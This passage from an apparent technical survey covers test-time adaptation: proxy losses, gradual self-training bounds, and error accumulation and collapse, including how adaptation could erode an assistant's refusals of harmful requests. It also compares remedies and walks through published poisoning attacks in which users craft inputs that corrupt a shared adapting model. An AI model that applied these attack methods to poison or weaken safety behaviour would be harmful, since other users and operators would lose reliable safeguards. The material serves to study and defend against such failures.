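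*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) points out that the evidence for conjugate pseudo-labels was at first mostly empirical, and Goyal and colleagues left open which real-world shifts self-training helps with. Developers also often shape an assistant's refusals with reinforcement learning, which maximizes a reward instead of fitting a known correct answer. The derivation of conjugate pseudo-labels doesn't cover that kind of training, so it gives no reason to expect entropy to be the right proxy for refusal.

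### Two worlds with the same inputs

No proxy is enough when a shift changes which responses are correct. For example, a developer might adopt a stricter policy on risky stunts than the one the assistant learned in training, while users keep sending the same requests. A method that uses only the requests and the current model would make the same update whether or not the policy had changed, so it cannot be right in both cases.

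Suppose the two policies disagree on 10% of requests, and the assistant can either help or refuse. Each response to a disputed request is wrong in exactly one world, so the error rates from these requests add up to 10% across the two worlds. The assistant therefore gets at least 5% of all requests wrong in at least one world. Collecting more unlabeled requests doesn't help, because the requests are the same in both worlds.

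The gradients lead to the same conclusion. Let z be the logit for helping with a disputed request and p the probability of helping. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇z if helping is correct and p∇z if refusing is correct. These gradients point in opposite directions, so to first order, any update that improves the response in one case makes it worse in the other.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions about the relationship between old and new data make learning possible. Several kinds escape the two-worlds argument:

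- **The rule is fixed.** Covariate shift excludes the second world by definition. The model still needs some evidence that carries over to the new inputs. The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues found in poorly represented languages is evidence of this kind.
- **Only the class proportions change.** Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones. If it starts to flag 18% of traffic, the harmful share must be one in ten, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. But if one request in a thousand is harmful and a new dialect has raised the false-alarm rate to 17.9%, the detector also flags 18%. The estimate is only as good as the assumption.
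- **The inputs move slowly.** If each class moves only a little at a time, a model may be able to track it.
- **Other information arrives.** A label, a judge's score or the text of the new policy can differ between the two worlds even when the requests don't.

Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even when very strong assumptions hold, the amount of data needed for learning can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also identifies settings in which most of that data can be unlabeled, so unlabeled inputs are provably useful there.

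### Gradual shift

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) shows that self-training can help a classifier adapt to a large shift when the data changes gradually. In gradual self-training, a classifier pseudo-labels data from the next period, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the process repeats. The paper tests this on classifying gender in photographs of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 1973. A classifier trained on the earliest photographs was 98% accurate on that period and 75% accurate on the latest. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised the 75% to 77%, while going through the intermediate years raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, direct self-training reached 33% accuracy and gradual self-training reached 88%.

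Their guarantee has four main conditions. In every period, some classifier must separate most of the data with a margin, a gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Each input must move by less than that margin between periods, the class proportions must stay fixed, and the inputs must not be too large on average. One round of self-training then satisfies

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

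where ρ is the largest distance that inputs move, 1/R is the margin, and α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could reach on the new data. The loss runs from 0 to 1. Even for tiny movements, the multiplier is about 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Starting from a loss of 0.001, it is at least 0.064 after five rounds and exceeds 1 after nine, when it no longer guarantees anything.

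Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. Even with no shift, a round of self-training can double the loss, whereas an unadapted model would keep its original loss. But when each class forms a symmetric bell-shaped cluster, their method recovers the best classifier after every small shift, given unlimited unlabeled data and a good starting classifier. This assumes that the two clusters never come too close together, because otherwise no one could tell from the data whether the clusters had swapped places or hadn't moved.

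Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with an additive one. For T rounds with n unlabeled examples each, the final error is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

where ε₀ is the initial error, Δ is the average distance between consecutive data distributions, and the O terms hide constants (and, in the last case, logarithms). The result requires that a small change in an input can cause only a limited change in the classifier's output and loss. It also implies a best number of intermediate steps. But chaining the paper's lemma for a single shift along the same path gives a bound of ε₀ + O(TΔ) for a classifier that never adapts. The theorem therefore limits how much harm gradual self-training can do, without proving that it beats leaving the model alone.

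The shift also has to be gradual in a narrow sense, with each input changing only slightly from one step to the next. When Kumar and colleagues instead mixed in a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, barely above the 33.0% for direct self-training. A new group of users would often cause this second kind of shift in an assistant's inputs. The share of requests in Swahili may grow slowly over a year, but each of those requests is entirely in Swahili from the start.

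### Recovery time and learnability

Zhou and colleagues asked how long a model takes to recover after a shift. They assume that, for every setting of the parameters within some distance of the original model,

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

Here α is the strength of the alignment and ζ is the amount of misalignment allowed. While the task gradient is large, the right side is positive, so lowering the proxy helps. Once ‖∇ℓ‖² falls below ζ/α, the inner product may be negative, so further steps may do harm.

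Recovery complexity is the number of batches after a shift until the chance of having an excess error above a target ε falls to δ or less and stays there. If the proxy has no misalignment, any method that sees only noisy proxy gradients needs on the order of

C / (B α² ε)

batches in the worst case, where B is the batch size and C reflects correlation between inputs. A simple method that takes one gradient step per batch achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the alignment makes recovery take four times as long, and doubling the batch size halves the time. In a one-parameter simulation with batches of 16, recovery took 322 batches at α = 0.05, 77 at 0.10, 19 at 0.20 and 4 at 0.50.

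The guarantee for the simple method also allows a very small amount of misalignment. It requires ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2, where μ describes how steep the losses are away from their minimum. With α = 0.1, μ = 1, a target error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, ζ can be at most 0.00025.

Correlated inputs carry less information, so a batch of B counts as only B/C independent inputs:

C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

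ϱ describes how slowly the dependence between inputs fades. At ϱ = 0.25, C is 5 and a batch of 64 counts as about 13 independent inputs. At ϱ = 0.81, C is 37 and the same batch counts as fewer than 2. These are worst-case figures, but they rest on an optimistic assumption that batch gradients are noisy but correct on average, so correlation only slows recovery. In the ImageNet-C experiment, strong correlation made the measured alignment negative, in which case waiting longer doesn't help.

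Learnability extends the analysis to a whole test stream. A stream is learnable if some method keeps the excess error below the target on all but a fraction ρ of batches (a different quantity from the distance ρ above). With K shifts in T batches and a recovery time of τ,

ρ ≤ δ + (K + 1)τ/T

For example, let δ be 5%, τ be 77 and T be 10,000. With 9 shifts the bound is about 13%, and with 99 shifts it is 82%. If an assistant's traffic changes too often, the theory provides almost no assurance, even when every recovery succeeds.

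The theory measures excess error against the nearby model with the lowest proxy loss. That model may behave badly, so a model can fully "recover" in this sense and still give many wrong responses. The alignment assumption limits this problem for the task loss. At the model that minimizes the proxy, ∇ψ is zero, so ‖∇ℓ‖² is at most ζ/α, and the task loss is within ζ/(2αμ) of the best available nearby. This bound gives little assurance of good behavior if ζ is large or if no good model exists nearby.

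None of this constrains the safety loss. In the two-loss example, the alignment ratio for the task is 1, higher than any that Zhou and colleagues measured on real images, while the ratio for safety is −0.25. To restore refusals, an operator would have to measure alignment for refusals separately, using labeled harmful requests from the shifted setting. A developer can do this before deployment only for shifts it anticipates, such as translation into poorly represented languages.

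## Error accumulation and collapse over long test streams

The gradient condition describes a single update, but a model that adapts continually makes thousands, and each starts from parameters that earlier mistakes have changed. Error accumulation is the growth of mistakes when a model repeatedly learns from its own wrong predictions. It can end in collapse, where the model gives nearly the same output for every input.

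Suppose the classifier that decides whether to refuse or comply receives three harmful requests, and each update changes only b, the number added to every logit. Request A has a logit of 0.4, so the classifier wrongly complies. Requests B and C have logits of −0.3 and −0.8, so it would refuse both. Training on the pseudo-label "comply" for A, with a step size of 1, raises b by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The logit of B is now 0.10, so the classifier complies with B too. Training on that wrong label raises b by another 0.47, which lifts C's logit just above zero, and the classifier now complies with all three requests.

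Requests that the classifier still refuses pull b back down. Once the classifier stops refusing a request, that request raises b instead, so the feedback loop gets stronger as it runs. Attackers can trigger the loop deliberately, and a similar one can arise in language models that are rewarded for matching their own majority answers.

### A two-class model of collapse

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) reduces this loop to a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a number from one of two bell-shaped clusters. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each cluster, labels each input with the cluster that fits it better, and then moves that cluster's estimates toward the inputs it just labeled.

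To match the running example, let the cluster centered on 0 be legitimate requests and the cluster centered on 2 be harmful ones. The analysis considers mistakes in one direction only, so some harmful requests get the label "legitimate" but never the reverse. The estimated mean m of the legitimate cluster then changes, on average, by

m_new = m + α q (ε g − m), with q = p₀ / (1 − ε)

Here α is the update rate, g is the true distance between the clusters, and p₀ is the true share of legitimate requests. The variable q is the share of all requests labeled "legitimate", and ε is the fraction of those that are harmful.

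In the paper's simulation, g is 2, α is 0.05 and p₀ is 0.5. If the classifier mislabels 10% of harmful requests, then out of 100 requests it labels 55 as legitimate (q = 0.55), and 5 of those are harmful (ε = 0.091). The estimated mean starts at 0 and moves to 0.0050, then 0.0099, then 0.0146. The steps keep shrinking and the mean levels off at εg, which is 0.18, so a constant error rate causes only limited drift.

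Collapse requires the error rate to keep rising, which can happen because a cluster that has moved and widened captures more of the other class:

| Harmful requests labeled legitimate | All requests labeled legitimate (q) | Harmful share of those (ε) | Where the mean settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

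In the last row, a single cluster covers all the data. The drift also speeds up, because each step is proportional to αq, which grows from 0.0275 to 0.05.

The speed of collapse depends on the update rate, the error in the pseudo-labels, the distance between the classes and their proportions. The proportions matter a great deal for an assistant, because if 99% of requests are legitimate, the estimated mean has to move only 1% of the way toward the harmful cluster to complete the collapse. The collapsed classifier would label every request legitimate and still be 99% accurate, so an operator tracking overall accuracy would barely notice.

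The theorem shows that the classifier collapses if errors keep rising fast enough, but it doesn't show that the moving clusters produce that rise. It also treats mislabeled inputs as typical members of their true class, whereas real mistakes tend to lie near the boundary and would pull the mean less. Hoang and colleagues' simulation provides some support. They fed the classifier 6,000 inputs in batches of ten and flipped 10% of the correct labels for one class at every step. The two clusters merged into one, while an undisturbed copy of the classifier stayed accurate.

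### Twenty rounds of the same conditions

Deployed systems often meet the same conditions repeatedly, as a security camera does when day and night alternate. Hoang and colleagues built a test that simulates this repetition. The model sees a sequence of 15 types of image corruption, all at the highest severity, 20 times over. A few classes dominate each batch. A method that accumulates useful knowledge should do at least as well in later rounds as in the first.

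Most of the methods they compared are attempts to prevent collapse. EATA filters its inputs and penalizes large changes to important weights. CoTTA and RoTTA learn from a slowly changing copy of the model, and TRIBE adds the original model as a further reference. ROID keeps averaging the adapted weights with the original ones, RDumb resets the model on a schedule, and PeTTA, the paper's own method, adapts more cautiously as the model moves away from its starting point. The error rates on ImageNet-C were:

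| Method | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| CoTTA | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 63.6% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RDumb | 72.2% | 72.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

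EATA ranked first after one round, where a conventional test would have stopped, but by round 6 it was worse than no adaptation. TRIBE stayed ahead of the unadapted model until round 11, then its error rose from 85.0% to 99.4% within two rounds. Shuffling the order of the corruptions in each round didn't change the pattern for RoTTA or PeTTA.

A method that is stable on one dataset can also fail on another. ROID was stable on ImageNet-C, but on CIFAR-10-C its error was about 73% in every round, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model.

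Which classes merged was partly predictable, because they generally had similar features in the original model. By the last round on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labeled almost every animal a deer and most vehicles airplanes. If refusal behaves the same way, the harmful requests that a model is most likely to stop refusing are those that resemble legitimate ones, such as a request for dangerous chemistry phrased as homework.

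### Why early gains reverse

Entropy minimization often helps for a while before it does harm. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in a network's embeddings, the internal vectors from which it computes its predictions. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps and measured how tightly the test images' embeddings clustered and how far those clusters lay from the average embeddings of the training classes.

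The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. Their distance from the training classes, by contrast, hardly changed while accuracy rose, then grew as accuracy fell. The correlation between changes in distance and changes in accuracy was −0.79. Entropy can keep falling throughout, because well-separated clusters produce confident predictions even when they have moved away from the positions the classifier was trained on.

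A second experiment complicates the earlier account of how a shared update corrects mistakes. The researchers removed every image that the model initially classified correctly, adapted it to the remaining ones, and tested it on separate images. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points. With 1,000 classes, a misclassified image can apparently still help the model learn which images belong together. The result is less reassuring for refusals, because when the only classes are "refuse" and "comply", a wrong prediction always favors the opposite class.

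The turning point varies between datasets, so an operator can't fix a safe number of steps in advance. Tracking the size of the weights doesn't give a timely warning either. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that the weights grow steadily under entropy minimization but explode only after accuracy has collapsed.

### Choosing settings without labels

A smaller learning rate slows the loop, but practitioners have to choose it without knowing the correct answers. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the learning rate and the number of steps per batch on images with Gaussian noise. The best and worst combinations differed in accuracy by 59.2 points for Tent and 64.4 points for SHOT, a method based on pseudo-labels.

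They also tested model selection with perfect information. For each batch, they ran the method for up to 50 steps and used the true labels to keep the most accurate version of the model on that batch. Accuracy improved for the first several batches and then dropped quickly, because the best version for one batch had adapted too closely to it and the next batch started from that version. Checking each update against labels from current traffic is therefore not enough to make a continual method safe, since the labels also have to represent later inputs.

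Discarding each update removes this dependence between batches. MEMO's average error rate across four common types of shift was 31.5% when it reset after each adaptation and 66.6% when it kept its changes, compared with 34.0% for the unadapted model. But keeping changes sometimes helps, as with Tent, whose error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 21.7% when it kept them and 26.9% when it discarded them.

Zhao and colleagues found that the methods worked best on models that already handled the shifted images fairly well, and that SHOT could make weak models worse. This is a problem for restoring refusals, which is most needed in the languages the model handles worst.

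Later work has studied more realistic ways to choose settings but has not solved the problem. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compares ways to choose settings without test labels. Only one adaptation method was robust to the choice of settings, and it reset the model at every step. The only consistently good ways to choose settings used either a few labeled test examples or some of the original training data. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports the same difficulty in medical imaging, where entropy and consistency fluctuate too much under shift to guide the choice reliably.

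As a partial substitute for labels, *The Entropy Enigma* estimates a model's accuracy on new data from how many predictions change during adaptation, giving more weight to predictions that were initially confident. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average. An operator might use them to notice that a model is doing badly overall, but an error of that size could hide a complete loss of refusals when harmful requests are rare.

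### Remedies and their costs

To compare methods over longer periods, Press, Schneider and colleagues built CCC (Continuously Changing Corruptions), a benchmark in which one corruption gradually fades out as another fades in. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual sequence. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, recently retested the main remedies on CCC and on four other long streams. With batches of 64, the accuracies were:

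| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 rounds | ImageNet-C, 20 rounds | CCC | Average of all five streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| New statistics only | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| Tent | 20.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 17.4% |
| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| SAR | 79.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% | 42.7% |
| CoTTA with a frozen teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% | 45.1% |
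| PeTTA | 83.7% | 36.9% | 13.4% | 46.6% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 53.3% |

These streams mix the classes within each batch, so they are an easier test than Hoang and colleagues' for methods that rely on batch statistics. Even so, simply replacing the statistics, without learning anything, did about as well as some more complex methods.

EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), filters out uncertain and redundant inputs. SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also skips uncertain inputs, because they tend to produce large, noisy gradients. It then favors weights where small changes barely raise the entropy, and restores the original weights if average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR with a penalty that discourages redundant features.

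Filtering wastes data, and SAR's search for stable weights takes extra computation at every update. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* tested methods on inputs that arrived at a constant speed, whether or not the method had finished adapting, and the 2020 method SHOT beat SAR. With two classes, EATA's usual threshold of 40% of the maximum entropy would admit any prediction with more than about 92% confidence, even if it was wrong.

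**Penalties on important weights.** EATA also adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its original weights θ⁰:

R(θ) = Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

The importance ωᵢ is large when a small change in weight i would strongly affect the original model's predictions. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that about 500 ordinary unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate ωᵢ on ImageNet, with the original model's predictions as labels.

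The penalty slows adaptation. On the shorter benchmark, it lowered EATA's accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8%. But on the medium difficulty level of CCC, EATA reached 35.4% with the penalty and 1.1% without it, a gain much larger than the earlier loss. Even with the penalty, EATA did worse than the unadapted model on a vision transformer (38.5% versus 42.0%), and strengthening the penalty didn't help.

**A slow teacher and random restoration.** CoTTA, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), keeps two copies of the model. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher slowly follows the student:

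teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

When the original model is unsure about an input, CoTTA's teacher model averages its predictions over altered copies of the input. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. Predicting on the extra copies takes time, and *CRoP* (2024) warns that the delays could rule out real-time use.

Sójka and colleagues show why a slowly updated teacher only postpones the problem. After n steps, the original weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors. With only CoTTA's basic training loss, the student's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 27.3% over one round to 7.9% over twenty.

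Freezing the teacher at the original weights raised those figures to 28.8% and 31.3%. The teacher's mistakes no longer compound, and the student can still learn by matching the teacher's predictions across differently altered versions of an image. But a frozen teacher can't adapt, and in the full version of CoTTA, freezing it reduced accuracy on the long ImageNet-C stream from 52.8% to 35.4%. A teacher that updated very slowly did better than a frozen one over 20 rounds but much worse over 100, so the right choice depends on how long the stream is, which an operator rarely knows.

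One variant of this approach, described in the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), filters out unreliable inputs before they can influence the teacher. Another variant, *CTTA-T* (2025), is for text models and randomly restores the teacher's weights instead of the student's, to avoid disturbing weights that the model needs for its answers.

**Updates that respond to divergence.** PeTTA tracks the average features of the inputs assigned to each class and compares them with the averages on ordinary data. It converts the difference into a score γ between 0 and 1, then sets

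penalty strength = γ λ₀ and update rate = (1 − γ) α₀

At γ = 0.8, the penalty reaches 80% of its maximum and the model updates at a fifth of its normal rate. PeTTA also has an anchor loss, which keeps the adapted model's predictions close to the original model's predictions on the same input. In Hoang and colleagues' test on ImageNet-C, the average error was 93.4% without these protections, 92.9% with a fixed weight penalty, 68.1% with the anchor loss alone and 60.5% with the full PeTTA method.

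PeTTA needs feature statistics from ordinary data, and its stability may be less general than it first appeared. In the original paper, its average error on CCC was 64%, compared with 83% for the unadapted model. When Sójka and colleagues retested it on CCC, its error was higher than the unadapted model's.

RDumb restores the original model after every 1,000 batches. Between resets, it minimizes entropy on filtered inputs, as EATA does, but without a weight penalty. On a set of corruptions reserved for tuning, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resets sacrifice little accuracy because the model reached its best accuracy within about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had improved.

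Hoang and colleagues argued that PeTTA works better than resetting the model, but their main comparison put RDumb at a disadvantage. They reset the model after every 1,000 images, whereas Press, Schneider and colleagues had recommended resetting it after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. When Hoang and colleagues lengthened the interval to 75,000 images, RDumb's error on ImageNet-C fell from about 73% to 67.6%. PeTTA was still ahead at 60.5%, on a stream with the class imbalance it was designed to handle. On Sójka and colleagues' more evenly mixed streams, RDumb had the best average of any method at a batch size of 64. But on the hardest level of CCC, one type of transformer was less accurate with RDumb (8.0%) than without adaptation (9.3%).

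### What an anchor restores

An anchor is a stored reference, such as the original weights, that limits how much adaptation can change a model. Hoang and colleagues justify anchors by assuming that the original model is "always well-behaved". But an operator who wants to restore refusals is adapting the model because the original misbehaves on the new inputs.

An inaccurate anchor can still be useful. In the ImageNet-C tests, the original model was only 18% accurate, but a frozen copy using fresh batch statistics could train a better student. Sójka and colleagues also damaged the original model with noise and found that frozen teachers still helped. Scattered errors like these can partly cancel out, but an assistant that complies with most harmful requests in one language makes the same error repeatedly, and an anchor would preserve it.

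The anchor loss shows how this happens. Suppose the original model has a 0.90 probability of complying with a harmful request, and a reliable label says it should refuse. If p is the adapted model's probability of complying, the gradient of the labeled loss with respect to the logit is p, and the gradient of the anchor loss is p − 0.90. With a weight of w on the anchor, the two balance at

p = 0.90 w / (1 + w)

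At w = 1, the adapted model settles at 0.45 and narrowly refuses. At w = 2, it settles at 0.60 and complies, even though it has the correct answer.

The other remedies preserve faults in different ways:

- **Scheduled resets** restore the original behavior completely. An assistant that had learned to refuse harmful requests in Swahili would lose that ability at every reset, until adaptation had repeated its earlier progress.
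- **Random restoration** does the same a few weights at a time, so it steadily erodes a repair that depends on many weights.
- **A frozen teacher** keeps supplying the original model's wrong answers as training targets. A slow teacher can eventually absorb a repair, but it absorbs new mistakes just as readily.
- **Weight penalties** protect whatever the original model did on the inputs used to measure importance. If those 500 inputs contain no harmful requests, the penalty has no particular reason to protect refusals.
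- **PeTTA's divergence score** rises when features move away from their usual averages, whether the cause is damage or a successful repair.
- **Filters** have no stored reference, but they select the inputs on which the current model is most confident, including any harmful requests it confidently answers.

The choice of inputs for the anchor therefore matters. PeTTA's anchor loss pulls the adapted model toward the original model's predictions on the shifted inputs, where the original model misbehaves. Its feature averages come from ordinary data, where the original model may behave as intended. An operator could extend this use of ordinary data by measuring which weights matter most on harmful English requests that the assistant correctly refuses, then penalizing changes to those weights. This would help protect existing refusals while leaving other weights freer to change. It would not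 teach the assistant to refuse the same requests in Swahili, which would still require another signal, such as a few labels or a separate judge.

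## Attacks by people who supply part of the test stream

An adapting model can collapse by accident, but a user can also deliberately cause errors by choosing what to submit. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers that process images from many users together. The reported harm ranges from mild to severe, largely because the studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

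### How one user's input changes another user's result

A frozen model computes each prediction from one input and a fixed set of weights, so an attacker who alters an image can make the model misclassify that image but cannot change its predictions for other images. Adaptation removes this protection because it makes the model's statistics or weights depend on the whole test stream. An attacker's images can then cause errors on images that the attacker never touched.

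One way to attack other users' predictions is to skew the batch statistics. Suppose a batch contains 20 images, and in one channel of the network the attacker's image has an activation of 100, another user's image has 3, and the remaining 18 have 0. The batch mean is about 5, and normalization subtracts it from every activation. The activation of 3 should stand out above the zeros, but it becomes about −2, so later layers treat the feature as weaker than average.

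An attacker can also influence the model's weights. In Tent, every image in a batch contributes to the gradient that changes the network's scales and shifts. Unlike a distorted mean, which affects only its own batch, the changed weights affect every later user until the operator resets them.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, wrote the attacker's problem as an optimization with two levels. Let M be the malicious inputs and U the other users' inputs:

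choose M to maximize Error(U; θ*), where θ* = Adapt(θ; M ∪ U)

At the inner level, the operator adapts the model to the whole batch as usual, and at the outer level, the attacker chooses which inputs to submit. In an indiscriminate attack, Error(U; θ*) is the error rate over all the other users' images. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model assign one chosen image to a chosen wrong class. In a stealthy targeted attack, the attacker also tries to keep the model accurate on everything else.

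Solving both levels exactly takes a lot of computation. Most adaptation methods take only one small gradient step per batch, so Wu and colleagues usually ignored the change in weights and attacked only through the batch statistics.

### Early attacks with generous assumptions

Wu and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded over 92% of the time on ImageNet-C when malicious images made up 5% of a batch. But their attacker knew the model's current weights and could read the other users' images, as a malicious insider might. Their indiscriminate attack also required the correct labels for those images.

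They left out methods that adapt to one image at a time, on the grounds that such methods predict each image independently. That is true of MEMO in its standard form, which discards its changes after each image, but not of single-image methods that keep their changes.

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked the online version of test-time training with the rotation task. Ten poisoned images cut its accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The attacker saw neither the model's weights nor its outputs, and crafted the images on a substitute model trained on similar data. The damage was much smaller when the poison was diluted, with accuracy dropping by 6.13 points at a poisoning ratio of 0.1.

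### How realistic limits change the estimates

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both attacks overstated the danger. An outsider normally can't see other users' inputs or the current weights of a model that keeps changing, and can't submit all the poisoned images before anyone else uses the service, as Cong's attacker did. They therefore gave their attacker only the original weights, which are often public, and the service's answers to the attacker's own queries. The poisoned images also had to arrive mixed in with other users' inputs.

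When they modified the earlier attacks to follow these rules, most of the effect disappeared. Across seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, the average error rate was 18.28% with no attack, 20.05% with Wu's attack and 21.73% with Cong's.

Su and colleagues designed a far more effective attack for the same rules. They used a local copy of the model and trained it on the service's answers to keep it close to the real one. They also made the poisoned images' internal features similar to those of ordinary images, so that the damage would spread to other users' inputs. Tent's error rate rose from 19.72% to 73.86%, well above the unadapted model's 43.81%. Error rates stayed below 20% for CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time or with the original model.

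The realistic limits greatly lower the estimates for the 2023 attacks, but they don't make simple entropy minimization safe. An attacked model can still do better than an unadapted one. On ImageNet-C, where adaptation helped a lot, the strongest attack raised Tent's error from 63.49% to 78.03%, but the unadapted model's error was 82.08%.

Wu's indiscriminate attack also assumed, unrealistically, that the attacker knows the correct labels. Even an insider who can read other users' images usually wouldn't know them. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, reran the attack using the model's own predictions instead. Against plain statistics replacement on CIFAR-10-C, this raised the error rate from 19.98% to only 21.04%, compared with 34.11% when the attacker had the correct labels.

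They then built an attack that needs no labels. In a well-trained network, the features of images in the same class cluster around a center. In the feature-collapse attack, the attacker searches for malicious images that push other images' features away from the center of their predicted class and toward the average of the whole batch. The attack raised the error rate to 38.87%, more than Wu's attack achieved with correct labels, and to 36.03% when the attacker knew only the original weights. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch in these tests. At 5%, the error rate was about 25%.

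This attacker is still more powerful than the one in Su's study, because they use the other users' images to measure the attack's progress. An attacker who can't see those images would need a different method.

### Resubmitting the model's own mistakes

The attack that takes the least expertise uses unmodified images. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) assumed an attacker who has labeled images and can see only the model's predictions. The attacker submits images from one class, notes which ones the model gets wrong, and submits those again. Each time, the model trains on its own wrong answer and becomes more confident in it.

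Over 500 rounds of attack on CIFAR-10-C, PeTTA's error averaged 47.0%, compared with 33.9% without the attack. ROID's error rose from 28.4% to 37.2%, while the error of the older CoTTA rose only from 31.1% to 34.2%. PeTTA had avoided collapse over twenty rounds of corruptions without an attack, so its weakness here suggests that stability under ordinary conditions is poor evidence of resistance to attack.

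On ImageNet-C, the attack raised the error of six of the seven methods by less than five points. The attacker also has to occupy the test stream for a long time, which an operator could notice. But ordinary users could produce the same pattern without meaning to, as Hoang and colleagues point out, because someone whose photograph gets the wrong label may well submit it again.

### An attack that leaves other predictions looking normal

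Most targeted attacks affect a whole class. If an attacker makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, the share of speed-limit predictions jumps, and an operator can see this without the correct labels.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack that affects only images with a trigger, such as a small patch, which the attacker might place on a physical object in front of someone else's camera. The attacker separately submits altered images to the shared service. When those images are in the same batch as a triggered one, adaptation makes the model assign the triggered image to the attacker's chosen class. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs.

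On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of triggered images, depending on the adaptation method and the trigger. On ImageNet-C, it succeeded on 88% to 97%. The proportions of predicted classes stayed close to those without an attack, with a divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for a version of the feature-collapse attack adapted to the same task.

An attack's success and stealth conflict, as a task loss and a safety loss can. In 99.9% of the steps used to craft the images, the gradients for success and stealth pointed in opposing directions. Adding the two objectives together lowered the success rate to 38%. Prioritizing success, and limiting how much the stealth objective could adjust the direction, restored it to 91%.

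The attack also changes how consistently the model classifies altered copies of the same image, somewhat more than Su's attack does. An alarm that tracks only class proportions would probably miss this attack, but one that also tracks this consistency might detect it.

The studies compare as follows. The results use different models, methods and measures, so they don't rank the attacks by strength.

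| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker submits | What the attack achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights and other users' images | 5% of a batch | Over 92% targeted success on ImageNet-C |
| Cong and colleagues | Data similar to the training data | Ten poisoned images, ahead of other users | Accuracy falls from 76% to 42% |
| Su and colleagues | Original weights and answers to own queries | Poisoned images amid ordinary traffic | Tent's error rises from 20% to 74% on CIFAR-10-C |
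| Rifat and colleagues | Current weights and other users' images, but no labels | 20% of a batch | Error rises from 20% to 39% on CIFAR-10-C |
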